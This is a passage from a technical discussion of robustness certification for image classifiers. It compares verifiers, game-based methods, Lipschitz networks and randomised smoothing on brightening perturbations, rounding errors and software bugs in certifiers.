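The objection about correctness applies equally to the game, the verifiers and the classifiers with built-in guarantees, because all three take the classifier's own label as given.

All three also usually work with norm balls, but some can be extended to other changes more easily than others. To cover uniform brightening, a verifier's user can put a layer in front of the network that adds the same number to every pixel, then check a range of that one number instead of 784 separate pixel values. The game can use brightening as a move, as Wu and Kwiatkowska did for video. A network with a built-in L2 guarantee is less flexible. Its certificate covers some brightening, but for a CIFAR-10 picture a radius of 0.42 allows fewer than two brightness levels.

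Rounding can invalidate the lower bounds from the game, most verifiers and Lipschitz networks. Randomised smoothing is a partial exception because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds. But the theorem assumes perfectly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

Software bugs can affect any of these methods, but verifying the certifier's code is much more practical for Lipschitz networks. Their certifier only has to bound a few matrix norms and compare each margin with a threshold, so Tobler and colleagues could verify the whole program. Nobody has done the same for a tool the size of α,β-CROWN.
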